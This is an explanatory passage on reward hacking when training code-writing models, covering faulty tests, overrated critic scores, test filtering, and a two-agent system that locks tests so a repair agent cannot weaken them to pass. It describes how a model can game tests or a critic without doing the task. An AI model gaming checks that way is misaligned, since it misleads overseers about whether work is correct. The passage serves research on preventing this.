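A coder trained on test results learns to pass the tests, which may not be the same as doing the task. If the tests for a median function contained only lists of odd length, the faulty version would earn the full reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. A learned critic can add to the problem if the coder learns to write code that the critic overrates. OpenAI keeps its training checks separate from its deployed reviewer out of a similar concern.

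Cao and He saw no reward hacking in their experiments. They reduce the critic's influence when it disagrees with the test results, and penalise the coder for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The first safeguard protects against a bad critic but not against bad tests, because a critic that agrees with a wrong test keeps its influence.

Better tests address the problem more directly. Xie and colleagues cut their training set from 26,443 programming problems to 18,820, partly by removing those with malformed tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of known correct programs and rejected more than 90% of known wrong ones. They still warn that their models might give high scores to incorrect or harmful code.

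Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, a different system despite the similar name, trained one agent to write tests and another to repair code:

1. The test agent reads a GitHub issue and the unrepaired project, and writes a test. It can't see any attempted repair.
2. The software checks that the test runs and fails on the unrepaired code, then locks it.
3. The repair agent changes the project's code but not the test. If its patch fails, it receives the output and can revise the patch up to five times.
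4. Hidden official tests decide whether the final patch is correct.

The lock prevents the repair agent from weakening a test to make its patch pass. The test itself can still be wrong, so the researchers also trained the test agent to write better tests. A test earned a reward only if it failed on the original code and passed on the official fix. The reward was 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separated other correct patches from incorrect ones.

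Both agents used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No tests | 61.2 |
| Untrained | Untrained test agent | 57.3 |
| Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 |
| Trained | No tests | 68.3 |
| Trained | Trained test agent | 72.6 |

Tests from the untrained agent made the results worse, much as self-written tests did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. After training, 62.2% of the agent's tests failed before the official fix and passed after it, up from 22.2%. With both agents trained, tests added 4.3 points, though some of this gain may come from the additional attempts, because Tao and colleagues did not match the amount of computation.

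More than a third of the trained agent's attempts still did not produce such a test. The repair agent can sometimes work around a test that is too strict, because it is allowed to submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong. It cannot do the same when a test is too lenient, because the software submits a patch as soon as it passes.
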